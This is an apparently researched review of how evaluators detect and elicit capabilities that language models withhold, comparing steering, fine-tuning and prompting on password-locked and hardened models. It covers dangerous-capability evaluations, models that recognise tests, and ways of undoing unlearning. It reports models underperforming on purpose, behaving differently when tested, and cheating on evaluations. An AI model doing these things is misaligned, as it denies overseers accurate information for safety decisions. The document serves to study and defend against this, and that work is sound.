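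In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of noise as the best score across several noise levels divided by the score without noise. The ratio was typically about 2 for models instructed to underperform. For two models trained to underperform, it averaged 1.09 on tasks where they withheld their ability and 1.04 on tasks where they did not. Picking the best of several noise levels tends to push the ratio above 1 by luck, so the small difference of 0.05 between these averages is more informative than either average alone.

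### Setting a coordinate

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, obtained much better results with coordinate-setting. Their method has four steps.

1. They record activations on about 40 questions, each asked once in the honest condition (for example, with the password) and once in the locked condition.
2. At each layer, they subtract the locked average from the honest average and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction $v$. They also note $t^*$, the average value along $v$ when the model performs honestly.
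3. They choose up to five layers, one at a time. Each time, they add the layer whose edit brings the locked model's answer probabilities closest to the honest ones.
4. On new questions without the password, they change the activation at those layers for every token:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t^* v$$

Here $h \cdot v$ is the activation's current coordinate along $v$. The formula replaces that coordinate with the honest one, $t^*$. For example, suppose activations had only two numbers, $v$ was (1, 0) and $t^*$ was 68. The edit would turn (−28, 5) into (68, 5) and (−20, −3) into (68, −3). The second number, which stands for everything else the model has computed about the question, stays the same.

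At a given layer, $t^*$ is also the same for every question, so the edit can't tell the model which option is right.

Le and colleagues tested this on eleven password-locked models with four-option school science questions. The locked models scored 77 to 98 percentage points below their honest level. The table shows the average percentage of that gap recovered on held-out questions.

| Model | Set to honest value | Fine-tuning | Set to 0 |
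| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98 | 102 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98 | 101 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98 | 100 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94 | 100 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 101 | 101 | 77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99 | 103 | 90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 101 | 99 | 96 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96 | 92 | 68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98 | 90 | 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99 | 102 | 74 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 101 |

Adding noise to the weights recovered at most 3%, and using a random direction recovered at most 1%. The small differences between coordinate-setting and fine-tuning mean little, because each run used 100 test questions and both methods scored close to the maximum. A figure above 100% means the model got slightly more questions right than it did with the password.

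Le and colleagues describe an earlier verdict that steering by addition fails on such models. These results overturn it for multiple-choice questions. Le and colleagues also tested their method on password-locked models released by another group. It recovered 99% and 94% of the gap in two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% in Gemma-2-9B. It had recovered 99% in their own locked version of Gemma-2-9B, so success depends on how a model was locked as well as on the model itself.

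### The measured threshold

The "Set to 0" column shows what happens when the edit erases the coordinate instead of giving it the honest value. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked value was −28 and the honest value was 68, which are 96 apart. The researchers tried values all along this range. Accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply about 61% of the way along, and then levelled off. The midpoint of the rise was therefore near

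$$-28 + 0.61 \times 96 \approx 31$$

Erasing the coordinate sets it to 0, which covers only 28 of the 96 units, or 29% of the distance. That is less than half of the shift the model needs, so erasing mostly fails, while setting the coordinate to 68 goes well past the threshold. Erasing still recovered about a third of the gap on average, but the result varied a lot between runs.

The threshold works like the unit in the lisinopril example, which stays inactive until its input is large enough. It also makes the right strength harder to find, because a researcher who starts small has no steady rise in accuracy to follow. Several strengths in a row may do almost nothing even though the direction is right.

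Erasing the coordinate can be enough when the honest value is near 0. This seems to explain some of the differences in the table, though the size of the honest value only weakly predicted the results across the eleven models.

Le and colleagues also use the threshold to explain why steering by addition failed. This explanation is incomplete, because adding 96 units along the same direction would also take an activation from −28 to 68. Their main comparison doesn't test this, so it doesn't show that setting a value works better than adding a well-chosen amount.

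However, there are good reasons to expect that it would. Activations start from different values, so adding 96 to one that is already at 60 would push it to 156. Additions at several layers can also accumulate, since each layer passes the residual stream to the next.

### Why the layer matters

Editing the five chosen layers recovered 97% to 100% of the gap on three of the password-locked models, while editing five random layers recovered 74% to 82%. Editing every candidate layer sometimes recovered even less. On Llama-3-8B it recovered only 45%, probably because so many edits disturbed other computations.

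*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) explains why an edit can work at one layer and fail at another. In this account, early layers write a withholding signal along one direction of the residual stream, and a later layer uses that signal to select an answer. An edit fails if it comes so early that the following layers write the signal again, or so late that a wrong answer has already been selected.

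The account was tested on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that withheld their ability because of an instruction, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Editing one layer closed at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs, with a median of 96%. The layer where the locked model wrote the signal most strongly predicted the best layer to edit fairly well (correlation 0.84).

This prediction doesn't depend on test scores, so it leaves less room for luck than the search Potertì and colleagues used for their role vectors.

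In some of the failed runs, the signal and the model's answer both formed gradually over the same layers, so no single edit could be made after the signal had formed but before the answer had. In one Mistral run, editing every candidate layer recovered only 16% of the gap.

### What the direction represents

Le and colleagues extracted the direction $v$ on one set of questions and tested it on another, using school science, general science, and the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. It carried over almost perfectly. If $v$ contained knowledge of a subject, it should have helped mainly in that subject. The table shows the average percentage of the gap recovered in four sizes of Qwen2.5.

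| Model size | Same subject | Different subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 99 | 98 |
| 3 billion | 95 | 92 |
| 7 billion | 94 | 91 |
| 14 billion | 87 | 97 |

A random direction recovered about 6%. The steering direction was the difference between two sets of activations on school science questions, so it can't contain specialist biology, yet steering with it restored the model's score in biology. Apparently, the direction represents the fact that the model is withholding something, and the withheld knowledge comes from the weights.

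Steering directions did not transfer between different ways of making a model withhold an ability. Le and colleagues extracted a direction from a model instructed to underperform and applied it to a model fine-tuned to underperform, where it recovered about 0% of the performance gap. Applying the fine-tuned model's direction to the instructed model gave low and erratic recovery. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, and models trained by reinforcement learning had a third.

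Steering directions transferred only partially between separately trained models, at 48% to 76%, even when the models were locked by the same method. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a direction extracted by telling a model to underperform will undo withholding that came from training.

The main practical difficulty is getting suitable honest examples. Just two pairs of honest and locked examples recovered 97% of the gap, and five pairs recovered 100%. But an evaluator facing a real case would not have the password and might never see the model perform honestly.

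### Programs and free text

Le and colleagues also locked models on short programming problems, where the model has to write its answer, and ran each program against a set of tests. The first two columns give the percentage of the gap recovered, and the last gives the drop in performance, in percentage points, from applying the edit when the password was present.

| Model | Set to honest value | Set to 0 | Accuracy lost with password |
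| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 99 | 92 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 92 | 51 | 4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 105 | 95 | −1 |
| Qwen3-4B (general model) | 39 | 19 | 22 |

Coordinate-setting worked well in the three models built for programming. In the one general model, it recovered 39% of the gap but damaged the model's normal coding ability. One general model is too few to tell whether this is typical.

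Steering failed more clearly on some models trained with reinforcement learning. When training had taught a model to give a wrong answer letter, the same kind of edit recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in three model families. But when the model had learned to underperform while writing freely, the suppression was spread over many tokens, and in three of four usable runs no edit restored the ability while keeping the text fluent. In the fourth, an edit at a single layer did both.

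The hardest case was a model with extra training that disrupted its activations whenever the password was missing. Under forced-choice scoring, coordinate-setting appeared to recover 89% of the gap. The figure was 94% to 99% when the model wrote its answer and the researchers checked nothing else. But much of the surrounding text was incoherent, and recovery was only 35% when that text also had to make sense.

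Le and colleagues also built a hardened version of a smaller model. The edit slightly lowered its accuracy, by 11% of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. With the password, the model still scored within four points of the original, so the ability was present. The failure of both steering and fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

Tan and colleagues restored the full ability in hardened models using a different method. As a model reads a password, it stores information about those tokens for later tokens to attend to. The researchers saved this information and inserted it when the model read a question without the password. They prove that this works in principle, because the model then computes the same thing as if the password were there.

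Surprisingly, saved information from a wrong password in the same format worked as well as information from the real one. The models had evidently learned to respond to anything that resembled the password. An evaluator would still need some idea of what the password looked like.

### Using correct answers instead of an honest reference

In their later paper *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) remove the need for an honest reference. They start with a few questions whose correct answers are known. For each question, they set target scores for the four answer letters, with the correct letter clearly ahead. They then search for a single vector that moves the scores toward these targets when added to the locked model's activations on all of the questions. The shifted activations replace the honest ones in the coordinate-setting formula.

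With 40 labelled questions, this raised accuracy on new school science questions from 5% to 85%, averaged over six locked models. Fine-tuning on the same 40 questions reached 88%, and the honest models scored 92%. Results ranged from about 70% for the two Mistral models to about 95% for the best Qwen model.

Fitting the labelled questions too closely made the vector worse. One version matched the target scores almost exactly and reached 92% on the labelled questions, but only 61% on new ones. A version restricted to the five directions with the strongest effect on the scores reached 84% on the labelled questions and 85% on new ones. With a single labelled question, the vector often learned only the letter of that question's answer. One model then gave that letter for 65 of 100 new questions.

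Most of what the vector recovered must have come from the weights. This method is close to training a vector, and trained vectors can store new information, but 40 answers with four options each contain only 80 bits. The vector also helped on questions that were not used to make it, and it raised accuracy on a second set of science questions to 68%, compared with 79% for the honest models.

The new vectors, built from labels, were almost perpendicular to the directions extracted from honest activations (median cosine similarity 0.05), but several worked equally well at the same layer. On one Mistral model, the honest direction recovered none of the withheld ability, while the vector built from labels raised accuracy from 2% to 72%. So more than one direction can restore the same ability, and a vector that works isn't necessarily the direction the model uses to withhold it.

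### Searching without labels or a reference

*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) describes a method for finding steering vectors without honest activations or correct answers. An algorithm adjusts a vector of fixed length, added at an early layer, to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. The search then repeats from new starting points, often requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. Finally, a person checks the steered outputs for anything interesting.

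The idea is that if adding a small vector causes large changes in later layers, the vector probably acts on something the model uses. Adding a random vector of the same length usually changes only the wording of the default answer. Most of the vectors the search found did little more than that, but a few had striking effects.

In one test, Qwen-1.8B had to add two pairs of numbers and multiply the sums. The prompt included an example that gave only the final answer, so the model answered immediately and was right 11% of the time. Seven of the 32 steering vectors made it write out the steps, and one of these raised accuracy to 63%. On the training question, the steered model first gave the wrong answer, 80, and then worked out the correct one, 99. Any answer that contained the correct multiplication was scored as correct, so some of the 63% may also have started with a wrong answer.

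The vector came from one unlabelled question and contained no answers. It triggered step-by-step reasoning, which the model could already do. The search found this behaviour without anyone having to think of it first.

Another vector from the search shows that a model can gain a specialist's manner without the knowledge. The vector made a larger Qwen model interpret ordinary questions as questions about the video game Minecraft. Asked how to tame a wolf, the steered model recommended raw fish, which is wrong in the game. Without steering, the same model correctly answered bones when the question mentioned Minecraft.

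The search can also miss subtle faults, which an evaluator most needs to find. Mack and Turner trained small models to produce odd phrases in response to certain sums, and a few of 100 vectors brought these phrases out. They then planted a subtler fault, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication for particular numbers, and no vector they tried revealed it. Tan and colleagues report that Mack, Panickssery and Turner did recover abilities in password-locked models in a 2026 follow-up, but they used small changes to the weights across several layers instead of a single added vector.

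### What evaluators recovered in the auditing study

In most of these experiments, the researchers had built the locked models themselves and knew what to look for. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a harder test. One team prepared five models, two of which withheld abilities, and another team had to identify those two without knowing how the first team had made them.

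Both models that withheld ability were versions of Llama-3.3-70B. One underperformed on many tasks and the other only on hacking challenges. The table combines results from the exercise with results from tests the researchers ran afterwards.

| Technique | Effect on the two withholding models |
| --- | --- |
| Training on one correct solution to the same task | Restored full performance in both |
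| Training on a solution to a different task | Large gains in the broad case, almost none in the narrow one |
| Changing the prompt | Small and unreliable gains |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | No gain |
| Adding noise to the weights | Small and inconsistent gains |

Changing the prompt also raised the scores of ordinary models, sometimes even when the added text was as irrelevant as Bible verses. The team couldn't tell these gains from signs that a model was withholding an ability. They classified one of the five models correctly before they were allowed to train the models, and two afterwards. They ran out of time to try training on the hacking task, where it would have helped.

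Even the successful training results may overstate how much withheld ability was recovered. Training on one solution raised the narrow model's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so some of the gain went beyond the ability that the password released. The team also kept the stage of training that gave the biggest improvement on the evaluation itself, so some of the measured gain is luck. On noughts and crosses, many models reached nearly 100% after training on one game, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves.

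Nobody in the study tried steering to recover the abilities. After the exercise, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious features in the activations, and they suggest steering with such features as future work. So it is unknown how coordinate-setting would have performed on these 70-billion-parameter models.

Newer work has improved training as an elicitation method. Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, studied cases where the only available supervisor is weaker than the model. Fine-tuning on the supervisor's solutions and then using reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. Neither method was reliable alone. According to a summary from MATS,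 a research training programme, the model must also be unable to distinguish training from normal use. Otherwise, it may perform well in training and underperform again afterwards.

Taylor and colleagues warn that models built to withhold an ability may be easier to unlock than models that come to withhold one on their own. Training gives the built models a fixed habit that a simple cue sets off. A model that withheld an ability for its own reasons might decide case by case whether to do so, or adapt to attempts to elicit it. Such a model could also be easier to catch if it reasoned openly about withholding the ability. Neither possibility can be tested, because there is no natural case in which the model's true level of ability is known.

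The warning applies especially to coordinate-setting, because the method depends on withholding being concentrated in a few directions that stay the same from question to question. Training a model on a single password could easily produce that pattern.

### Releasing an ability and adding expertise

Coordinate-setting brought the eleven models back to about their honest level. The subject knowledge almost certainly came from the weights, because the edit is the same for every question and a direction extracted from school science restored scores in biology. The recovered scores alone don't rule out added knowledge, because the models already scored close to the maximum on these questions with the password and had little room to go higher. For the same reason, the edit mostly leaving accuracy unchanged in models that were already performing honestly is weak evidence.

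Password-locked models score far below their potential because of a single obstacle introduced in training. A physician vector steers an ordinary model, which has no known obstacle of this kind. When an ordinary model misses a question about lisinopril, it may lack the relevant fact, fail to recall it, or make a mistake partway through its reasoning. On MedQA, none of Liu's fixed vectors reliably brought out the latent ability that majority voting did.

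These experiments suggest that when an expert vector produces an unusually large gain, the most likely explanation is that something was holding the default score down. If steering toward "physician" raised a medical score by 40 points, for example, the researcher should look for a poor prompt, a problem with the answer format, or training that had taught the model to underperform.

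## What this means for dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers and governments use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. An evaluator who relies on steering can miss an ability the model has, or mistake expert-sounding answers for competence. Fine-tuning is less likely than steering to miss an ability, and careful scoring helps evaluators tell competence from style. Steering is more useful for studying why a model behaves as it does in a test.

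### How steering leads evaluators astray

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find security flaws in software. They extract a "security researcher" vector, add it to the activations, and give the model a program with a known flaw.

If a steered model fails a hacking evaluation, it may lack the skill. But the vector may also have been applied at the wrong layer, too weak to have an effect, so strong that it made the answer incoherent, or unrelated to whatever was limiting the model. On medical questions, Liu's fixed vectors failed to bring out ability that a simple majority vote recovered. An evaluator who concluded from a similar failure that a model can't hack could lead a developer to release it with too few safeguards.

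A steered model may write a confident report that blames the wrong part of the program. The report has the right vocabulary and layout, so a hurried grader may pass it. The usual way of tuning a steering vector makes this more likely because it favours the steering strength at which the trait shows most clearly.

Overestimating a model is usually less dangerous than underestimating it, but it still does harm. A developer may withhold a model that would have helped defenders, and repeated false alarms make people take later warnings less seriously. Evaluators can also overestimate a model without steering it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, warns in its guide to autonomy evaluations that an estimate may be too high if evaluators wrongly treat some failures as spurious. That mistake is tempting when a failed answer sounds expert, because the model seems to have come close.

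### Scoring that ignores how an answer sounds

For hacking, the best test is whether the attack works, because a model can't pass it just by sounding like a hacker. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of the software much more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol did. During the test, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

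Outside evaluators also score completed tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success on 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the hardest category, so the test can still measure improvement. A steering vector that added only style should leave these success rates unchanged.

Completed tasks can mislead evaluators in other ways. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that completes a task by exploiting a fault in the test hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model completed each task, as well as whether it did.

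Questions with known answers are the next best option. Tone can't affect the score, but it can still be skewed by a model's preference for certain answer letters, and a gain on one exam may not carry over to another. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested 65 altered versions of Llama-3-8B on the biology part of WMDP and on a separate AISI biology evaluation. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

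Some tasks are too dangerous to carry out, so an expert has to judge a written plan. Before grading, another model or a person can remove most of the style by rewriting every answer as a plain list of claims and steps, without the confident phrasing and unnecessary jargon. Experts then mark the steps against a key written in advance, without knowing which answers came from the steered model. Someone also has to check a sample of the rewritten answers, because a knowledgeable rewriter may fix mistakes in the originals.

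A useful control is to steer a small model known to lack the skill. If its scores rise too, the grading still rewards style, and the size of the rise roughly shows how much.

### Refusal and inability

In hazardous fields, a model may score badly because it refuses to answer. An intervention that stops the refusals will raise the score even if the model knows no more than before.

| | Refused | Right | Wrong | Score | Accuracy when it answers |
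| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before steering | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30% | 50% |
| After steering | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |

The score rose by 20 points because the model now answers more questions. The share of its answers that are right hasn't changed. The extra 20 right answers still matter for misuse risk, since a user can now get them, but they are not evidence that steering made the model better at the subject.

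Accuracy on answered questions can also mislead, because the refused questions may be harder or easier than the rest. In this example, the evaluator should compare accuracy on the 60 questions that the model answered both times, because any gain there can't come from fewer refusals. For the same reason, studies that steer a model toward an expert role in a hazardous field should report refusals separately.

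*TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that someone has altered to remove their safeguards, scores harmful compliance separately from general ability, which it measures with MMLU-Pro. With both scores, an evaluator can detect an alteration that makes a model answer every request but also makes its answers worse. But general ability is only a rough guide to dangerous ability, so the evaluator would still need a test in the hazardous field.

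Developers can avoid much of the problem by testing a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic did this when it tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a political or commercial influence campaign by itself. The released model refused, so testing it alone would not have shown whether it had the ability. The helpful-only version tried, but remained well below the ability needed.

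Anthropic also releases some models in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these two share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. If Mythos does better on a test of hazardous capabilities, the safeguards are the obvious explanation. An outsider who saw only Fable's score could easily mistake a blocked answer for missing knowledge.

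A helpful-only model doesn't refuse, but it can still underperform because it gives wrong answers on purpose or because the prompt is poor.

### How developers and institutes elicit capabilities

In its published practice, AISI mostly improves the conditions a model works under. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and "agent scaffolds", programs that let a model work through a task over many steps. It also lists setups in which several copies of a model criticise each other's work. According to AISI, such techniques can improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more computing power in training would. The list doesn't include steering or fine-tuning.

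Under the protocol, evaluators should also set a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data separate from tuning data, and report negative results. Following these rules would have prevented several problems in studies of expert vectors, such as choosing a layer and strength using the same questions that produce the reported score.

Repeated attempts matter because a model may succeed only some of the time. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a single attempt would miss the ability 70% of the time. Ten attempts would miss it only about 3% of the time:

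$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$$

When an attacker can tell that an attempt has worked, as with a break-in, it is reasonable to count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. That rule makes little sense for a multiple-choice exam, where guessing would eventually produce the right letter.

The length of each attempt matters too. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. In separate work on agents, it found that raising the compute limit changes both measured capability and how fast the best models appear to be improving. A steering study that cuts off answers after a few hundred tokens can't establish the most a model can do.

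Anthropic uses models without refusal training in several evaluations. Its September 2026 system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing) describes an influence-campaign test that included a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the card for Mythos 5.2 also covers outside testing, in a section on a METR report about the model's capabilities.

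Fine-tuning is more clearly useful for testing withheld abilities and open models, whose weights anyone can download. Taylor and colleagues, some of them from AISI, found that training on a correct solution was the most effective way to restore withheld abilities. In October 2026, AISI reported on open biological models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but its effects did not necessarily last after fine-tuning. This matters for the most capable closed models too, because AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

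One of Anthropic's system cards describes inhibiting the internal representations of "evaluation awareness", meaning the model's recognition that it is in a test. That section appears alongside tests of sabotage and reward hacking, while the evaluations of chemical, biological and other dangerous capabilities are in a separate chapter. So Anthropic used this kind of steering to study behaviour, while helpful-only models, tools and repeated attempts contribute more to eliciting capabilities.

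This division makes sense given who might misuse a model. People who can only send text to a closed model can't steer it. Anyone with the weights can either steer or fine-tune the model, and would probably choose fine-tuning if it worked better.

Evaluators also need a rule for uncertain results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model meets it if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the model meeting this threshold, and strengthened its tests of safeguards in response. If developers must respond whenever they cannot rule out a capability, steering a model and finding nothing is no reason for reassurance, because weak elicitation rules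 out very little.

### A cyber test with its conditions stated

A test of OpenAI's models that AISI ran in November 2026 and reported in December shows how much the conditions matter. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra had 11 completed runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

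With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that the model's true success rate in this setup is above about 78%. The stated conditions determine what that rate means outside the test. Two of them, the lack of defenders and the setup error, also appear in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Condition | Effect on what the result means |
| --- | --- |
| Cyber safeguards off | Measures ability, and doesn't describe the public version |
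| No human help | The model made the break-in work by itself |
| No planted way in | The model had to find its own route |
| No security team watching | A real company might have noticed and responded |
| A setup error that gave the models a head start | The network was easier to break into than intended |

A short time limit would also have changed the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An evaluator who stopped every run after five hours would have recorded no successes in 12 attempts and might have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

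None of this required steering. The models had an objective and enough time, and their safeguards were off. To show that a "hacker" vector adds something, a researcher would have to start from a baseline this strong, and a vector could not improve GPT-6.2 Astra's result on this network. GPT-5.6 Sol would be a better subject, because a vector that enabled it to break in would be strong evidence of a latent ability.

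### The case for tampering with the model

Che and colleagues argue that evaluators should test a model by tampering with it, which means altering its weights or activations, as well as by prompting it. They reason that nobody can try every prompt, so the worst behaviour that prompting reveals is only a lower limit on what the model might do. If tampering brings out more than prompts do, evaluators can use it to prepare for prompts that no one has discovered yet.

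They tested this on unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology, then tried to recover it with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. One of the prompts presented the questions as part of an answer key verified by experts. The table shows WMDP biology scores in per cent for the original model and four of the unlearning methods.

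| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 unlearned models, and at least as well as a private AISI prompt attack on 60 of them. These counts overstate the evidence, since 64 of the models are snapshots from eight training runs, but the gaps are large. TAR resisted fine-tuning better than the other methods, though the TAR model was also much worse at ordinary tasks.

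New facts learned during fine-tuning are unlikely to explain most of these recovered scores. A single training step on 64 biology texts without hazardous content raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One small update on harmless texts could hardly have taught the model that much hazardous biology.

The original model, whose knowledge nobody had suppressed, is an exception. The best prompt attack raised its score to 75%, while the best tampering reached 71%. The difference is small and comes from one model, but it suggests that tampering gives a safer estimate mainly when an ability is being suppressed. Otherwise, a good prompt may do as well or better.

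### Whether the argument covers steering

Che and colleagues make their claim about cautious estimates only for fine-tuning. Although steering is also a kind of tampering, their study doesn't support the conclusion that it gives a safer estimate than prompting.

Their closest test to steering was a trained change to the activations at layer 5. They optimised it on 64 biology questions and applied it to the tokens of a fixed line of text before each question. Its success correlated with that of the prompt attacks, but a method can correlate with prompt attacks and still underestimate how much performance they recover. If prompts recovered 10, 20 and 30 points on three models and steering recovered 5, 10 and 15, the correlation would be perfect, and steering would recover only half as much each time.

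The correlation was also less reliable against AISI's private attack, where only harmless fine-tuning and pruning (removing the least important weights) still showed a clear relationship.

Steering is not inherently better than prompting. In the studies of professional roles, a short prompt usually worked better than a steering vector, so an evaluator who replaced prompting with steering could get a lower estimate of what the model can do.

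Coordinate-setting is the main counterevidence. On many password-locked models, it restored withheld abilities about as well as fine-tuning did. It requires either examples of the model performing honestly or questions with known answers, and it failed on some models with extra training to resist it. An evaluator with known answers could also fine-tune on them.

Steering can still add information. Che and colleagues tried to predict how successful the best prompt attack on each model would be from the results of other attacks. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when they used only prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could also use tampering. An evaluator could similarly use steering as one more measurement alongside prompting and fine-tuning.

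### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in normal use, for example by refusing more, following rules more carefully, or hiding an ability. Researchers can use steering to study this. They extract a vector from the difference between the model's activations on texts that resemble tests and on texts that resemble ordinary use, then push its activations toward ordinary use during the test.

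Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks by default and 60% with this vector, while random vectors of the same size leave it at 20%. The model evidently had more ability than its default score showed, and the leading explanation is that it recognised the test. The evaluator should stop relying on the default score. But the vector may also have reduced refusals, so the evaluator needs to count refusals separately or repeat the experiment on a helpful-only model.

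A result of 20% both with and without the vector is harder to interpret. The model may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or the vector may not have affected its recognition. Checking whether the model still writes "this looks like a test" is not enough to tell which, because steering may remove that sentence without changing the underlying behaviour. Telling expertise from style is difficult for the same reason, since steering may add medical vocabulary without adding expertise.

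The most convincing check uses a model researchers have trained to behave one way in tests and another in ordinary use. They then know what the steered model should do, just as they know the full ability of a password-locked model. Success would show that the method can work, but would not guarantee that it works on a model that developed its own way of recognising tests.

If steering makes a model take more harmful actions, evaluators learn that its good behaviour in the test was partly conditional. Its ability to carry out those actions may not have changed. A behavioural test measures what the model tends to do, so evaluators need a capability test to find the best it can do when it tries.

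### What a null result is worth

Finding nothing is stronger evidence that a model isn't withholding an ability when the method is more likely to reveal one. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is withholding a dangerous ability. If it is, steering would reveal the ability 45% of the time, and fine-tuning 95% of the time. These figures are invented for illustration, and the calculation assumes at first that neither method gives false alarms.

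The table shows what would happen with 1,000 such models.

| | Steering | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withheld ability, found | 90 | 190 |
| Withheld ability, missed | 110 | 10 |
| No withheld ability | 800 | 800 |
| Chance of a withheld ability after a null result | 12% | 1% |

Steering finds nothing in 910 of the models, and 110 of those have the ability. In general, if $p$ is the starting probability and $s$ is the share of withheld abilities that the test finds, the probability after a null result is

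$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

This gives 0.11/0.91, or about 12%, for steering and 0.01/0.81, or about 1%, for fine-tuning. A null result from steering therefore lowers the evaluator's estimate of the risk only from 20% to about 12%, which is probably not enough to justify releasing a model without safeguards.

Trying more vectors may not help much. If ten vectors each had an independent 45% chance of finding the ability, ten null results would bring the probability that the model has it below 0.1%. But vectors built from similar data for the same model tend to fail for the same reasons. If they all fail together, the probability stays at 12% no matter how many vectors the evaluator tries.

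The 95% figure for fine-tuning could also be too high, since fine-tuning mostly failed on the hardened model that Le and colleagues built. If fine-tuning found only 60% of withheld abilities, a null result would still leave a 9% probability of a withheld ability, not much lower than after a null result from steering in the main example.

Evaluators can estimate the real figures by testing each method on models with a known withheld ability. These estimates will be too high if, as Taylor and colleagues warn, the withheld abilities in such models are unusually easy to elicit.

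False alarms mainly weaken the evidence from positive results. Suppose both methods wrongly report an ability in 10% of the models that aren't withholding one. Among 1,000 models, steering would then give 90 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so a model that tested positive would have a 53% chance of withholding an ability. With fine-tuning, the chance would be 70%. False alarms would barely change the chance after a null result, which would be 13% for steering and 1% for fine-tuning. If graders reward style, steering's false-alarm rate could easily be higher than 10%, which would make a positive result even weaker evidence.

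### Choosing between the methods

The three methods need different access and support different conclusions.

| | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | Sending text to the model | Reading and changing activations | Changing weights, or a training service |
| Cost | Low for one prompt, high for long runs with tools | Low for one vector, higher for a search over layers and strengths | Needs good solutions or a way to score attempts; sometimes very few |
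| A positive result shows | A user could get this performance, if the prompt didn't supply the answer | With good controls, the weights probably support the ability; a trained vector may have added information | The model has the ability or can learn it quickly |
| A null result shows | Little if the model refuses or withholds; more after many attempts with tools | Very little, because the vector may have failed | The strongest evidence of the three that the ability is absent, but not proof |

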